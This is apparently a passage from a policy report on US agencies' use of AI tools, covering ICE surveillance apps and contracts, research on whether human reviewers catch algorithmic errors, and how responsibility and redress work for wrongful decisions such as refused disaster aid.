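A federal case in Oregon on warrantless immigration arrests has produced some of the best evidence of how agents use these tools. ICE agents testified that they used ELITE during operations there in late 2025. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports that testimony and court findings indicate that ELITE and a face recognition tool contributed to street arrests. This undermines DHS's description of ELITE as a tool for cleaning up addresses. However, the case concerns whether the arrests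 were legal, and a warrantless arrest can be unlawful even if agents had the right name and address.

Illinois and Chicago sued DHS in January 2026 over its enforcement methods, and the case also concerns the Mobile Fortify app. According to Facia, a face recognition vendor, DHS maintains that the app is lawful, uses highly reliable matching standards and searches specific immigration data without scraping social media. A published error rate would make the reliability claim much easier to judge.

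In July 2026 three people who had observed immigration enforcement sued DHS, according to Raw Story's *Trump DHS accused of scanning peaceful protesters' faces* (2026). They allege that the department illegally recorded them and then revoked their membership in its trusted traveler programs, which speed up airport and border checks. If DHS did scan their faces, the software may have identified all three correctly. A more accurate app would make it easier to harm observers in this way, so accuracy tests cannot show whether a use is acceptable.

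Information about a person in ICE's files can also feed into CBP's border screening, according to Maine court records described in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026). As a result, someone who persuades an ICE agent on the street that a record is wrong may encounter the same record again at an airport.

### Watching a million people

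*TRSS Wins $125M ICE Data Analytics BPA* (Smith, 2026) reports that ICE's September 2026 agreement with Thomson Reuters Special Services is worth $125 million over five years. The data company will help ICE monitor up to a million people. If ICE spends the full amount and monitors a million people throughout, the cost will be $25 per person per year. At that price, officials have little budgetary reason to choose carefully whom to watch.

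According to Wilkinson's *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* (2026), the defense contractor CACI provided a similar service from September 2020 to March 2025, for which the government committed about $106 million. More than 50 companies responded when ICE asked about a replacement. In July 2026 ICE planned to give Thomson Reuters the work without competition. It dropped that plan in August after feedback from industry, and then received a single offer.

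ICE has asked for data including court and property records, social media posts, and travel and location data. 404 Media's *ICE to Pay Thomson Reuters $125 Million to Find ‘Voter Fraud’* reports that the July plan also mentioned Social Security numbers and ethnicity, as well as investigations of immigration fraud and what ICE called "voters fraud". The million may not all be people, since ICE's earlier request referred to "individuals or entities of interest", according to FedScoop's *ICE seeks proprietary data and tech*.

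The agreement must comply with DHS's AI directive, which bans improper large-scale surveillance and improper predictions of future behavior. Monitoring a million people is large-scale in any ordinary sense, and ICE's stated goal of identifying criminal behavior "before crime and fraud can materialize" sounds very much like predicting it. Whether the work violates the directive therefore depends on whether it uses AI and whether it is improper.

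ICE has not acknowledged that AI is involved, and told Wilkinson only that it would assess any AI the company uses. But DHS had justified its original choice of Thomson Reuters partly by citing the company's "model-based risk scoring", so ICE should have been able to complete that assessment before signing. When Wilkinson asked about safeguards against misuse, a DHS spokesperson declined to discuss "law enforcement sensitive methods".

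ICE could defend some versions of the service, such as one that monitors people for whom judges have issued warrants and sends an alert when one of them registers a new address. Each person would be on the list for an individual reason, and each alert would report a fact that an officer could check. Scoring people by their risk of future crime is much harder to defend. Suppose that 1,000 of the million people will commit fraud in the coming year, and that a model correctly flags 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It would flag 900 people correctly and 9,990 wrongly, so about 92 percent of its flags would be wrong. Real models are unlikely to be that accurate. A critic told Wilkinson that most research finds no consistent way to predict who will become a criminal.

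The contract can comply with the ban only if ICE sets limits that it has not made public. ICE should record a reason for adding each person, remove people when the reason no longer applies, and keep risk scores out of decisions about whom to stop or arrest. It should also control who receives the alerts, because under the CACI contract it wanted to be able to share information with partners abroad, and a foreign police force may never learn that ICE has withdrawn an alert.

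### How good is the agencies' case?

DHS defends Mobile Fortify mainly on the grounds that it saves time, because agents in the field often have little information and would otherwise have to search several systems. According to Nextgov, the department also says that three ICE face recognition services reduce the time investigators spend searching for images by hand. The time savings are plausible, since a phone search should be much quicker than driving someone to an office to take fingerprints. But DHS has not published how much time is saved, and a fast search that returns a wrong match can put an innocent person in custody overnight.

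Officer safety is another possible benefit, though DHS does not list it in the app's inventory entry. An agent who knows that someone has a violent record can call for help. But an agent has to be fairly close to photograph a face, so the warning may come late. ELITE could be more useful because officers can read a dossier before they set out. A mistaken warning may also lead an agent to use force sooner.

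The argument that face recognition prevents mistaken stops is weaker, because the agent has usually stopped the person before taking the picture. The app could still shorten a mistaken stop. A citizen without identification might be released within a minute if the app found the right passport photograph, which is better than relying on an agent's hunch. But if scanning is easy, agents may stop more people on less evidence, and mistaken stops could increase even as each one became shorter. DHS would need to record both the number of stops and how long they last.

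DHS could run a small trial to get a first estimate of how often the app is wrong in the field. For a month, agents at a few offices would take fingerprints after every face match that might lead to detention and record whether the prints supported the match. This would work only where the matched record includes fingerprints. It would also lead agents to release some of the people the app had wrongly matched.

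## Making human review more than a formality

A person takes the last step with Mobile Fortify, ELITE and ICE's tip summaries, and DHS cites such review as a reason to class some tools as lower-impact. That argument works only if the person can stop a mistake, because an officer who accepts every address on the screen has no effect on the outcome.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs evidence other than the output itself, time to look at it, the skill to judge it, and the authority to reject the output. A reviewer with all four should reject an output now and then, since no tool is always right.

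Human review can fail if the reviewer lacks evidence to weigh, training to interpret it, or someone to tell about errors. Officers who used CBP's Mobile Identify app saw only an instruction, so they had no evidence to weigh. A volunteer who checks damage labels may have the photograph but no training in interpreting it. A county official may notice that a map is wrong but have nobody to tell.

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes two ways to test oversight under the EU's AI Act. One is a checklist, which might ask whether reviewers know that people tend to overtrust AI and whether they have a stop button. The other is an experiment that measures whether oversight works. The checklist is cheaper, but an agency could satisfy every item on it even if its reviewers never use the stop button.

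Someone above the individual reviewer also needs the authority to switch the AI off. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI that evaluates job applicants from automatic transcripts, which contain more errors for some applicants than for others. The person handling an application can ignore the AI's evaluation, while staff who oversee the whole system, or its compliance with the rules, can switch it off. A rescue coordinator who finds three wrong labels on a damage map needs to reach someone with that power, or the other coordinators will keep using the map.

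### Why people accept wrong answers

Automation bias can lead people to act on a wrong output or fail to act because the machine raised no alert. Reviewing alerts can prevent only the first kind of mistake.

Experience reduces the bias but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. A tool that erred this often would probably not stay in use for long, so the figures do not carry over directly to hospitals or operations centers. But ten correct suggestions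 were enough to win the readers' trust, and a new tool could easily produce that many in its first hour.

Details that accompany an output can also change how people judge it. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 people to compare a robber's face with three candidates that software had supposedly found. All three were look-alikes who were presumably innocent. In one task, the researchers randomly gave the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. People rated the candidate with the highest score as most similar to the robber, at 4.21 on a seven-point scale, against 3.20 for the one with the lowest. The scores did not affect whom people picked, but 110 people picked one of the three. In the other task, the researchers randomly chose a candidate to describe as having committed similar crimes,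 and people picked that candidate most often.

That second result raises a concern about Mobile Fortify, which returns possible matches along with biographical details. An agent who reads about a deportation order may see a stronger resemblance than there is. CBP could reduce this risk by showing the matched photograph first and the rest of the record only after the agent has judged the likeness.

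### The case against relying on oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions a machine makes alone, 14 emphasize human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms, while most research suggests that people cannot do so reliably.

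An agency can satisfy a ban on fully automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Giving that person real discretion may not help, because people often override algorithms in the wrong cases. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London believed that matches from a live face recognition system were correct three times as often as they actually were. Explanations can make people trust wrong answers more. The reviewer's task is also odd, because an agency adopts a tool that outperforms its staff and then asks the same staff to find the tool's mistakes.

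Green also objects that oversight rules make flawed tools look acceptable. An agency can praise an algorithm's precision when adopting it, then point to the human reviewer when someone complains. Detroit police once arrested a man solely because of a face match that was clearly wrong. The police chief, who had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The officers should have investigated further, but they had not chosen the system. Green would require agencies to justify each tool in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to win public approval before using it. If a tool is too unreliable to use without a human check, the agency should improve it or drop it.

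The best argument for human review is that people sometimes have information the machine lacks. Catherine Taylor lost her housing assistance because of a false record, which one conscientious person later discovered. Green acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a risk-scoring tool's errors. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of algorithms in the courts, cites research in which some judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations.

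These examples suggest that review is worthwhile when the reviewer obtains new evidence. An agent who takes fingerprints after a face match gains far more new evidence than one who looks again at the same two photographs. The examples do not vindicate the policies that Green criticizes, because most of those policies don't specify what the reviewer should know. Green's demand for proof would push agencies toward reviews that gather new evidence. Public approval takes time, though, so a relief agency would have to seek it before the hurricane season.

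### Cadets, face matchers and tired operators

Few experiments have tested military reviewers. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 US Army cadets at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. The cadets had seven or ten seconds for each image. They gave an answer, received advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The comparison group was 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries.

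In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public, but these figures appear to include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI's advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain the difference but cannot prove it. Their estimates adjust for the cadets' better practice scores, but the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after three more years of exposure to AI.

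The same study reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials and concludes that people distrusted the AI more often than they overtrusted it. The number of trials suggests that this figure includes people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change, so it probably exaggerates the distrust. Distrust can still be deadly, as it was in 1988, when, according to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it.

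Matching faces is closer to the work of a border officer. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 78 pairs of faces to 129 members of the public, for two, five or ten seconds each. People first decided alone whether a pair showed the same person. They then saw the answer from a simulated system, which they knew to be right 92.3 percent of the time, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 65.3 to 78.9 percent, as they corrected 1,513 mistakes and abandoned 138 right answers.

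This is a large improvement for the people, but the system alone would have done better. They fell short of its 92.3 percent because they often overruled it when it was right. If a border post had such people check the system using only the two photographs, the check would add errors. Real officers can look at the traveler for longer, ask questions and examine the passport, none of which the experiment allowed.

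*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a study that involved the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, reports a more hopeful result. Its 295 participants judged whether 80 faces were real or computer-generated, with guidance that was wrong for half of the faces. On average, they agreed with the guidance on 30.3 of the 40 faces where it was right and 17.3 of the 40 where it was wrong. Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance strategically.

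A simpler explanation is that the guidance swayed participants about equally whether it was right or wrong. In an earlier study, people without guidance were right about 67 percent of the time. At that level of skill, someone who ignored the guidance would still agree with about 27 of the 40 right answers and 13 of the 40 wrong ones. Participants agreed with roughly four more in each group. Their own judgment of the faces limited the damage, but they do not seem to have been good at telling when to follow the guidance.

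Long shifts may make matters worse. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports an experiment on detecting undersea threats. Automatic cues did not improve detection when participants were alert, but performance with the cues held up as they tired. However, tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. An analyst's certainty on the second night of a flood is therefore a poor reason to skip a check.

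### When the machine leaves one choice

Review is also supposed to ensure that somebody takes responsibility. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how this changes when software narrows the reviewer's options. They had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone in ten 40-second videos. In each video the drone got into trouble, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of six listed actions or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI left all six available or grayed out those it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one.

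A safe action was always available in the first nine videos. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that they were responsible for the crash.

People with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and there was no significant difference among those three groups. The number of options accounted for about 36 percent of the variation in people's ranked answers about their own responsibility (calculated from H = 98.87), a large effect. It accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation in how responsible they held the system, and their views of the developer did not differ significantly.

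The people with one option also decided faster and crashed less often, while those with two did no better than those with six. So the safest design was the one in which people felt least responsible. Their reaction seems reasonable, because they had very little control. It would be unfair to hold such a person accountable for the decision, and if nobody else is accountable, there is a responsibility gap.

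Participants could always reject all the actions, but they did so in only about 50 of some 2,800 decisions, probably because rejecting did nothing to save the drone. A reject button is a real option only if it leads to a workable alternative. A police officer who gets a phone alert to detain someone needs another course of action, such as taking fingerprints or calling a colleague. The experiment's participants were not professionals, nobody could get hurt, and the AI's advice was safe until the last video, so the results don't show whether people with more options would catch its mistakes.

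### Forty-eight seconds per alert

Even a skilled reviewer with real authority can run out of time. Suppose that one analyst receives 600 alerts in an eight-hour shift. With no breaks, that leaves 48 seconds for each. Suppose also that 5 percent of the alerts are wrong and that the analyst catches 40 percent of those:

Wrong alerts: 600 × 0.05 = 30

Caught: 30 × 0.40 = 12

Passed: 30 − 12 = 18

The catch rate is assumed, but it is not far from the 45.5 percent that the very experienced radiologists managed when the suggestion was wrong.

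The analyst will also reject some correct alerts. If the analyst rejects 3 percent of the 570 correct alerts, the agency discards 17 of them. Together with the 18 wrong alerts the analyst accepts, that makes 35 mistakes, compared with 30 without review. Review reduces the total only if the analyst rejects fewer than about 2 percent of the correct alerts.

As with thresholds, the consequences of each error can matter more than the total. Losing 17 correct alerts is probably acceptable if it prevents 12 wrongful detentions, but not if each alert marks a house where someone may be trapped.

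A proper check may involve opening a warrant, comparing two addresses and making a phone call. If that takes four minutes, 600 alerts need 40 hours of work, or five analysts on eight-hour shifts. One analyst could check only 120 in a shift, and would have 48 seconds for each alert if assigned all 600. Vuletić (2026), in *Strategic Risks of AI-Enabled Automation*, predicts that commanders in a military headquarters under such pressure will confirm that staff followed the procedure instead of judging the recommendation. The article is theoretical and has no data, but a person with 48 seconds could probably do little else.

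Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He was talking about IT work, not rescue or detention, and the plan was to give AI agents minimal privileges and monitor them continuously. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser to CBP's chief information officer, favored keeping humans in the loop.

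Rojas is right that an agency cannot cut five analysts to one and still review everything properly, but that does not justify letting the software act alone. The agency could review fewer alerts, or stop using the tool for decisions that need a review. Monitoring may be enough for a computer network, where an administrator can often undo a bad change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that people who review only a system's overall performance can cover many more decisions but see harm to individuals late. That delay is unacceptable when the person harmed is in a cell. Still, an official who admits that nobody is checking gives the public something to dispute, which a nominal reviewer does not.

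### Comparing the remedies

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the system's output is a popular remedy that even Green considers promising, though the cadets and the face matchers both answered first and some still gave up right answers. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, people switched to the system's wrong answer in 33 percent of cases when they had called their first answer a guess, and in under 7 percent when they had called it definite. Deciding first may protect a firm opinion better than a weak one. Recording the first answer also lets the agency see how often the system changed a reviewer's mind and whether it should have.

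The agency could go further and never show reviewers the machine's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions, 76 of which the AI had answered wrongly. Seeing the AI's top two answers helped people on questions the AI had got right but gave them no meaningful gain on those it had got wrong. People who answered smaller parts of a question, without seeing the AI's answers, did not show this pattern. Someone checking a damage map could be asked "Is the roof still on?" instead of "Do you agree that this house is destroyed?"

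Showing the AI's uncertainty has a weaker record. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 75 people matched faces with the help of an AI's verdict, accompanied by a similarity percentage in half of the trials. The percentage raised accuracy by 1.13 points overall and did not help when the AI was wrong. In another experiment in the paper, 94 people did about equally well whether they believed the AI was 95 percent or 70 percent accurate. The West Point cadets were more discerning, changing their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser had supposedly undergone extensive testing and in 4.6 percent when testing was supposedly still under way.

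A confidence score may be more useful for choosing what people review. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* describes a baggage scanner that sends an X-ray image to a human inspector only when the algorithm's confidence is low. If 120 of the 600 alerts had low confidence scores, the analyst would have four minutes for each. Nobody would see the mistakes among the high-confidence alerts, so the analyst should also check a random sample of those.

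Planted errors are the most useful of these measures because they show whether the others are working. *The extended hollowed mind* proposes counting how often people correct deliberately flawed suggestions and how long they spend checking. An agency needs a fair number of planted errors to estimate the catch rate precisely. If an analyst catches 8 of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 64 percent. If the analyst catches 40 of 100, the range narrows to about 30 to 50 percent, but planting 100 errors at ten per shift takes ten shifts. The planted errors should resemble the tool's real mistakes, and the software must withdraw each one before anyone acts on it. Supervisors should also mix in alerts they know to be correct, because otherwise analysts could score perfectly by rejecting everything doubtful.

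A second reviewer can help if the two work separately. Two analysts who each catch 40 percent of the errors would together catch 64 percent if their mistakes were independent, so about 11 of the 30 wrong alerts would pass instead of 18. If they split the alerts instead, each would have 96 seconds per alert, which is better only if the extra time raises the catch rate above 64 percent. In practice their mistakes will overlap, since the same blurred photograph may fool both. Hua and colleagues also describe earlier research in which people followed a partner's wrong identification, whether the partner was a person or a computer, so the second reviewer should not see the first one's answer. Two reviewers will also reject more good alerts, so a third person should settle disagreements. This is expensive and makes most sense for decisions such as detention.

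Capping the number of alerts gives reviewers more time, but time alone may not help much. The face matchers' final accuracy was 77.6 percent after two seconds with a pair of faces and 79.8 percent after ten. Extra time helps more if the reviewer can use it to open a file or phone a county. When the tool produces more alerts than the cap allows, the agency can raise the tool's threshold and accept more misses, or send the extra alerts to another team, but it should never count an unread alert as approved.

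Reviewers also need protection when they overrule the machine. An agent who rejects a correct match may have to explain why a wanted person walked away, but can blame the app after accepting a wrong one. Allegheny County requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for any override, a practice that Green wants researchers to evaluate, along with several others. The rule may prevent careless overrides, but it makes agreeing the easy choice. Asking for a short reason whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees would remove that imbalance. An agency should also promise in writing to judge reviewers on the evidence they had at the time, which matters most where a junior officer might have to contradict a system the commander likes.

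### Signs that review has become nominal

An agency can often tell from its own records whether anyone is still reviewing the tool's alerts. The override rate is informative only when compared with the tool's tested error rate. If tests show that 5 percent of alerts are wrong and reviewers reject 3 of 600, at least 27 of the 30 wrong alerts are getting through. If only one alert in a thousand is wrong, the same three rejections may be too many. The agency should look at each reviewer's rate separately, because someone who rejects nothing can go unnoticed in an average.

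Review times are also easy to check. An analyst who accepts 600 alerts at four seconds each spends 40 minutes of an eight-hour shift on them.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no overrides | The tool is very accurate | The catch rate on planted errors |
| Reviews that take seconds | The cases are obvious, such as a cow on a border camera | Whether reviewers opened the image or source document |
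| No recorded reasons, or the same phrase every time | The form has no space for reasons, or offers only a menu | Whether reviewers can explain a random sample of recent decisions |

If these checks confirm that human review is a formality, the agency has delegated the decision to the software, even if its forms record a human decision. It must then fix the review or decide whether the software may make this decision at all. In the meantime, a relief agency might reasonably let the software keep routing water trucks, but a unit that detains people should stop acting on matches until its reviewers can show that they catch the wrong ones.

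## Assigning responsibility and giving redress

Even when human review has become a formality, someone's name is still on the decision, and the person it harmed still needs somebody to correct it. Assigning blame is separate from giving redress, since an agency can discipline an official and still give nothing to the family it wrongly refused aid. It can also pay the family without deciding who was at fault.

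### One refusal and five people

Suppose a river floods a town and leaves a meter of water in a family's house. The water drains before an aircraft photographs the street. The roof is intact, so a damage model labels the house undamaged. An analyst approves the label along with hundreds of others, and an official signs a letter refusing the family money for repairs. No inspector visits. FEMA's figures on remote inspections after Hurricane Ian describe payments, not refusals, but an agency with too few inspectors could easily use the same kind of map to refuse people aid.

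The supplier is answerable for what it told the agency. If its tests showed that the model misses indoor flooding and it did not tell the agency, it deserves much of the blame. The agency can enforce its contract, and if the supplier lied about test results to get paid, the government can sue under the False Claims Act for three times its losses. The family is in a weaker position because it has no contract with the supplier, and state courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. The supplier may also argue that it built what the government ordered. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a military helicopter, the Supreme Court protected contractors who follow reasonably precise government specifications and warn of the dangers they know about. Courts disagree about whether that defense extends to civilian products.

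If the supplier did warn the agency, the official who bought the model must explain why the agency used it on flooded houses anyway. The official couldn't be expected to find every fault, but should have asked for a trial on a past flood, with inspectors checking inside some of the houses.

The chief AI officer is responsible for the tool's classification and for any waiver of its safeguards. If an official signs every refusal but normally has only the model's label to base the decision on, the officer is wrong to accept that the signature makes the model not high-impact. The officer could learn what the official relies on by asking how the office works.

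It would be unfair to blame the analyst for missing water that no aerial photograph could show. The analyst is responsible for obvious errors, such as a label on the wrong house, but only if there was time to catch them. A supervisor who assigned 600 labels in a shift is responsible for errors in the labels nobody had time to check.

The deciding official had the best chance to stop the mistake, because the family's application was in the file. If the application included a photograph of a mud line on the living room wall, and the official signed without opening the photograph, that was the clearest failure in the chain of decisions. If the family sent no photographs, the official still knew that nobody had inspected the inside of the home.

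Neither the analyst nor the official is likely to pay damages. Under a 1988 law, the United States replaces its employees as the defendant in most negligence suits over their work, so they face discipline at most. Everyone may also have taken reasonable care, leaving what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which no one can fairly be blamed for the harm. The family's claim does not depend on finding someone at fault, because eligibility for aid is based on damage and need.

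### The records that can settle it

| Person | What they can be held to | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Honest test results and warnings | Test reports, the contract, notes on the version in use |
| Buyer | A tool that suits the job | The stated requirement, trial results, faults known at purchase |
| Chief AI officer | A classification based on how staff use the output | The written determination, the impact assessment, any waiver |
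| Analyst | A check as careful as time and evidence allowed | The image on the screen, the time spent, the day's caseload |
| Deciding official | Weighing the family's evidence | The application, a log of the documents opened, the reasons given |

The agency also needs one entry that links the house to the model version, photograph, building outline, score and threshold, so that a reviewer can rerun the model. If correcting a misaligned outline changes the label, the error came from the input. If the label stays the same, either the model missed the damage or the agency was using it to judge something that an aerial image cannot show.

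Federal guidance on keeping such records leaves a gap because each agency decides when a use of AI stops being a personal convenience and becomes a federal record. Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, reports that the National Archives tells agencies to retain AI use and results as a record if they rely on them to make decisions or conduct official business. A damage label that leads to a refusal clearly belongs in the file. But an official who asks a chatbot to condense the family's application might call that a convenience, even if the summary is all the official read.

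The agency can't count on the supplier to have a copy of the logs. In Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, the company showed that it cannot see the military's prompts to its model Claude or directly observe how the military uses it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). This protects sensitive information, but it means only the buyer, or a contractor running the system for it, can keep the logs.

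### Appealing to FEMA

The family's first remedy is to appeal to FEMA. Under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster relief law, applicants have 60 days after they receive notice of a decision to appeal, and FEMA must decide within 90 days of receiving the appeal. A family that receives its letter on October 1 and appeals on the last day, November 30, may wait until the end of February for a decision. The family should appeal as early as it can because it may be living in a wet house while it waits.

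A family disputing a denial of aid should send photographs, repair estimates and receipts, and ask for a copy of its file and a visit from an inspector. But it is hard for the family to know what to dispute when the letter gives only "insufficient damage" as the reason. If the family knew that the evidence was a photograph of the roof, it would know to send pictures of the walls. An agency that relies on a damage label assigned from a remote image should therefore disclose the label and the date of the image in the letter.

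Appeals also correct one case at a time, while a model repeats its mistakes. Suppose the model's blind spot leads to 400 wrong refusals, 15 percent of those families appeal and 80 percent of the appeals succeed:

400 × 0.15 × 0.80 = 48

The other 352 families get nothing. When one appeal reveals a fault in the model, the agency should search for every refusal with the same cause and reopen it without waiting for the family to ask. It can do this only if it recorded which version of the model produced each label.

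### What the courts will hear

A family that loses its appeal will find it hard to sue. Under the Stafford Act, the federal government is not liable for claims based on how an agency or employee performs, or fails to perform, a "discretionary function or duty" in carrying out the Act. This protects other federal agencies as well as FEMA, so it would probably cover a federal military unit that supplied the map.

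The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people seek money from the United States when its employees negligently cause injury or loss, contains a similar exception for discretionary decisions, which applies even if the official abused that discretion. A claimant must first file with the agency, normally within two years, and can go to court if the agency denies the claim or does not decide it within six months.

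The Supreme Court set out limits to the exception in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). A baby caught polio from an oral vaccine, and the family argued that a federal agency had licensed the vaccine without first receiving the required test data. Under the Court's two-step test, a court first asks whether the employee had any choice, since there is no discretion to disobey a specific mandatory rule. If there was a choice, the court then asks whether it was the kind of policy judgment that the exception is meant to protect. The claim about the missing data could go ahead because the rules left the agency no choice.

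The family in the flooded town could try the same argument. Choosing to use aerial images to help more people quickly is a policy judgment, and a court would almost certainly decline to review it. Skipping a test that memo M-25-21 requires looks more like the conduct in *Berkovitz*. But the memo leaves agencies much discretion over how to test, and a court might not find it specific enough. Its testing rule also applies only to uses classified as high-impact. Even if the family got past the exception, it would have to show that a private person would be liable under state law for similar conduct, which is difficult when the complaint is about a refusal of public aid. The tort law also generally does not cover the negligence of independent contractors, so it may matter who employed the analyst.

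The Administrative Procedure Act lets people challenge the decision itself instead of claiming damages. A court can set aside an action as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, contradicted its own evidence, or gave an explanation too implausible to attribute to expertise. An official who never looked at the photograph of the mud line ignored an important part of the problem. A family that won would usually get a new decision rather than money.

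But the disaster law's immunity can block this route too. In *Barbosa v. Department of Homeland Security* (2019), Texas residents who had applied for aid after storms argued that FEMA had used unpublished eligibility criteria. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the immunity barred their suit. Constitutional claims have a better chance, since courts have generally been willing to hear them, and so do claims that FEMA broke a rule that gave it no discretion. A court could probably order FEMA to decide an appeal that is months overdue.

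The immunity makes sense for choices about where to send crews or how to divide a budget, because officials who fear a lawsuit over each choice may act too slowly. It is much harder to defend for a factual mistake about one house. Whether a living room was under water is a factual question that a judge could answer without running the relief effort. Congress could keep the immunity for policy choices and let courts review refusals based on factual errors.

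### The department's own watchdogs

Courts hear few of these cases, so accountability depends largely on people inside the government. In early 2025 DHS's inspector general, who audits the department from within, reported on how it governs AI. According to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds*, the report praised the department for appointing a chief AI officer and setting up working groups, but found 20 areas for improvement. DHS had adopted an AI strategy in 2020 without a plan for carrying it out. DHS officials agreed with all the findings.

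The most important findings concerned the two offices meant to protect the public. Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* reports that the Privacy Office had no formal process for choosing which programs to review for privacy compliance or for ensuring that it finished the reviews. Several reviews were incomplete in 2024, including some on generative AI tools. The Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties had not finished its draft framework for judging AI risks and had no formal process for overseeing tools already in use. The inspector general blamed a lack of resources and recommended giving the civil rights office enough for continuing oversight.

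In March 2025 DHS moved to dismiss nearly all the staff of its civil rights office and of two ombudsman offices, which handle complaints about immigration detention and immigration services. The department said the offices obstructed immigration enforcement. Civil rights groups sued in April, arguing that DHS could not abolish offices that Congress had created by statute. DHS then told the court it would keep them open to perform their legal duties.

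DHS has made some progress on the inspector general's other concerns. GAO found the published inventory complete in February 2026, and the department revised its AI directive that September. But an inventory lists tools, and someone still has to investigate how those tools affect people. The civil rights office is still part of the department in late 2026, but it has no independent say over AI waivers, as Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out in October. Its continued existence doesn't show how many complaints it can handle. A family that complains to the office should also appeal to FEMA at the same time, because a complaint may not pause the 60-day appeal period.

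### A question from Congress

Members of Congress can ask about decisions that no court will review. On October 29, 2026, Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House judiciary and oversight committees, wrote to President Trump about AI in military decisions. Wilkinson reports that they requested a closed briefing by November 11 on how the White House keeps AI inputs and outputs, its supplier contracts, its security safeguards and any past incidents. They did not demand the records themselves.

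The letter cited press reports that in December 2025 the president had asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of their president. It also cited the strike on the school in Iran and a near miss in which US forces prepared to intercept a ship they had misidentified. The letter is not evidence that a chatbot caused either military error, and it raises that possibility for the school strike only conditionally. Press accounts attribute that strike to a combination of failures, and a record of what the software showed and what officers did next could help to separate them.

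Raskin and Garcia argue that the president's exchanges with a chatbot belong to the public under the Presidential Records Act of 1978. That would require the White House to preserve them, but the public generally must wait at least five years after a president leaves office to request such records. As members of the minority party, they also could not issue a subpoena on their own. Congress would get better evidence if it required agencies to keep AI logs for any decision to use force, detain someone or refuse aid, and gave inspectors general access to those logs while the people involved are still in their jobs.

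### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to rule out a harmful use in advance. US defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine can kill without a human decision. In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

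On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with it. The formal designation followed on March 3.

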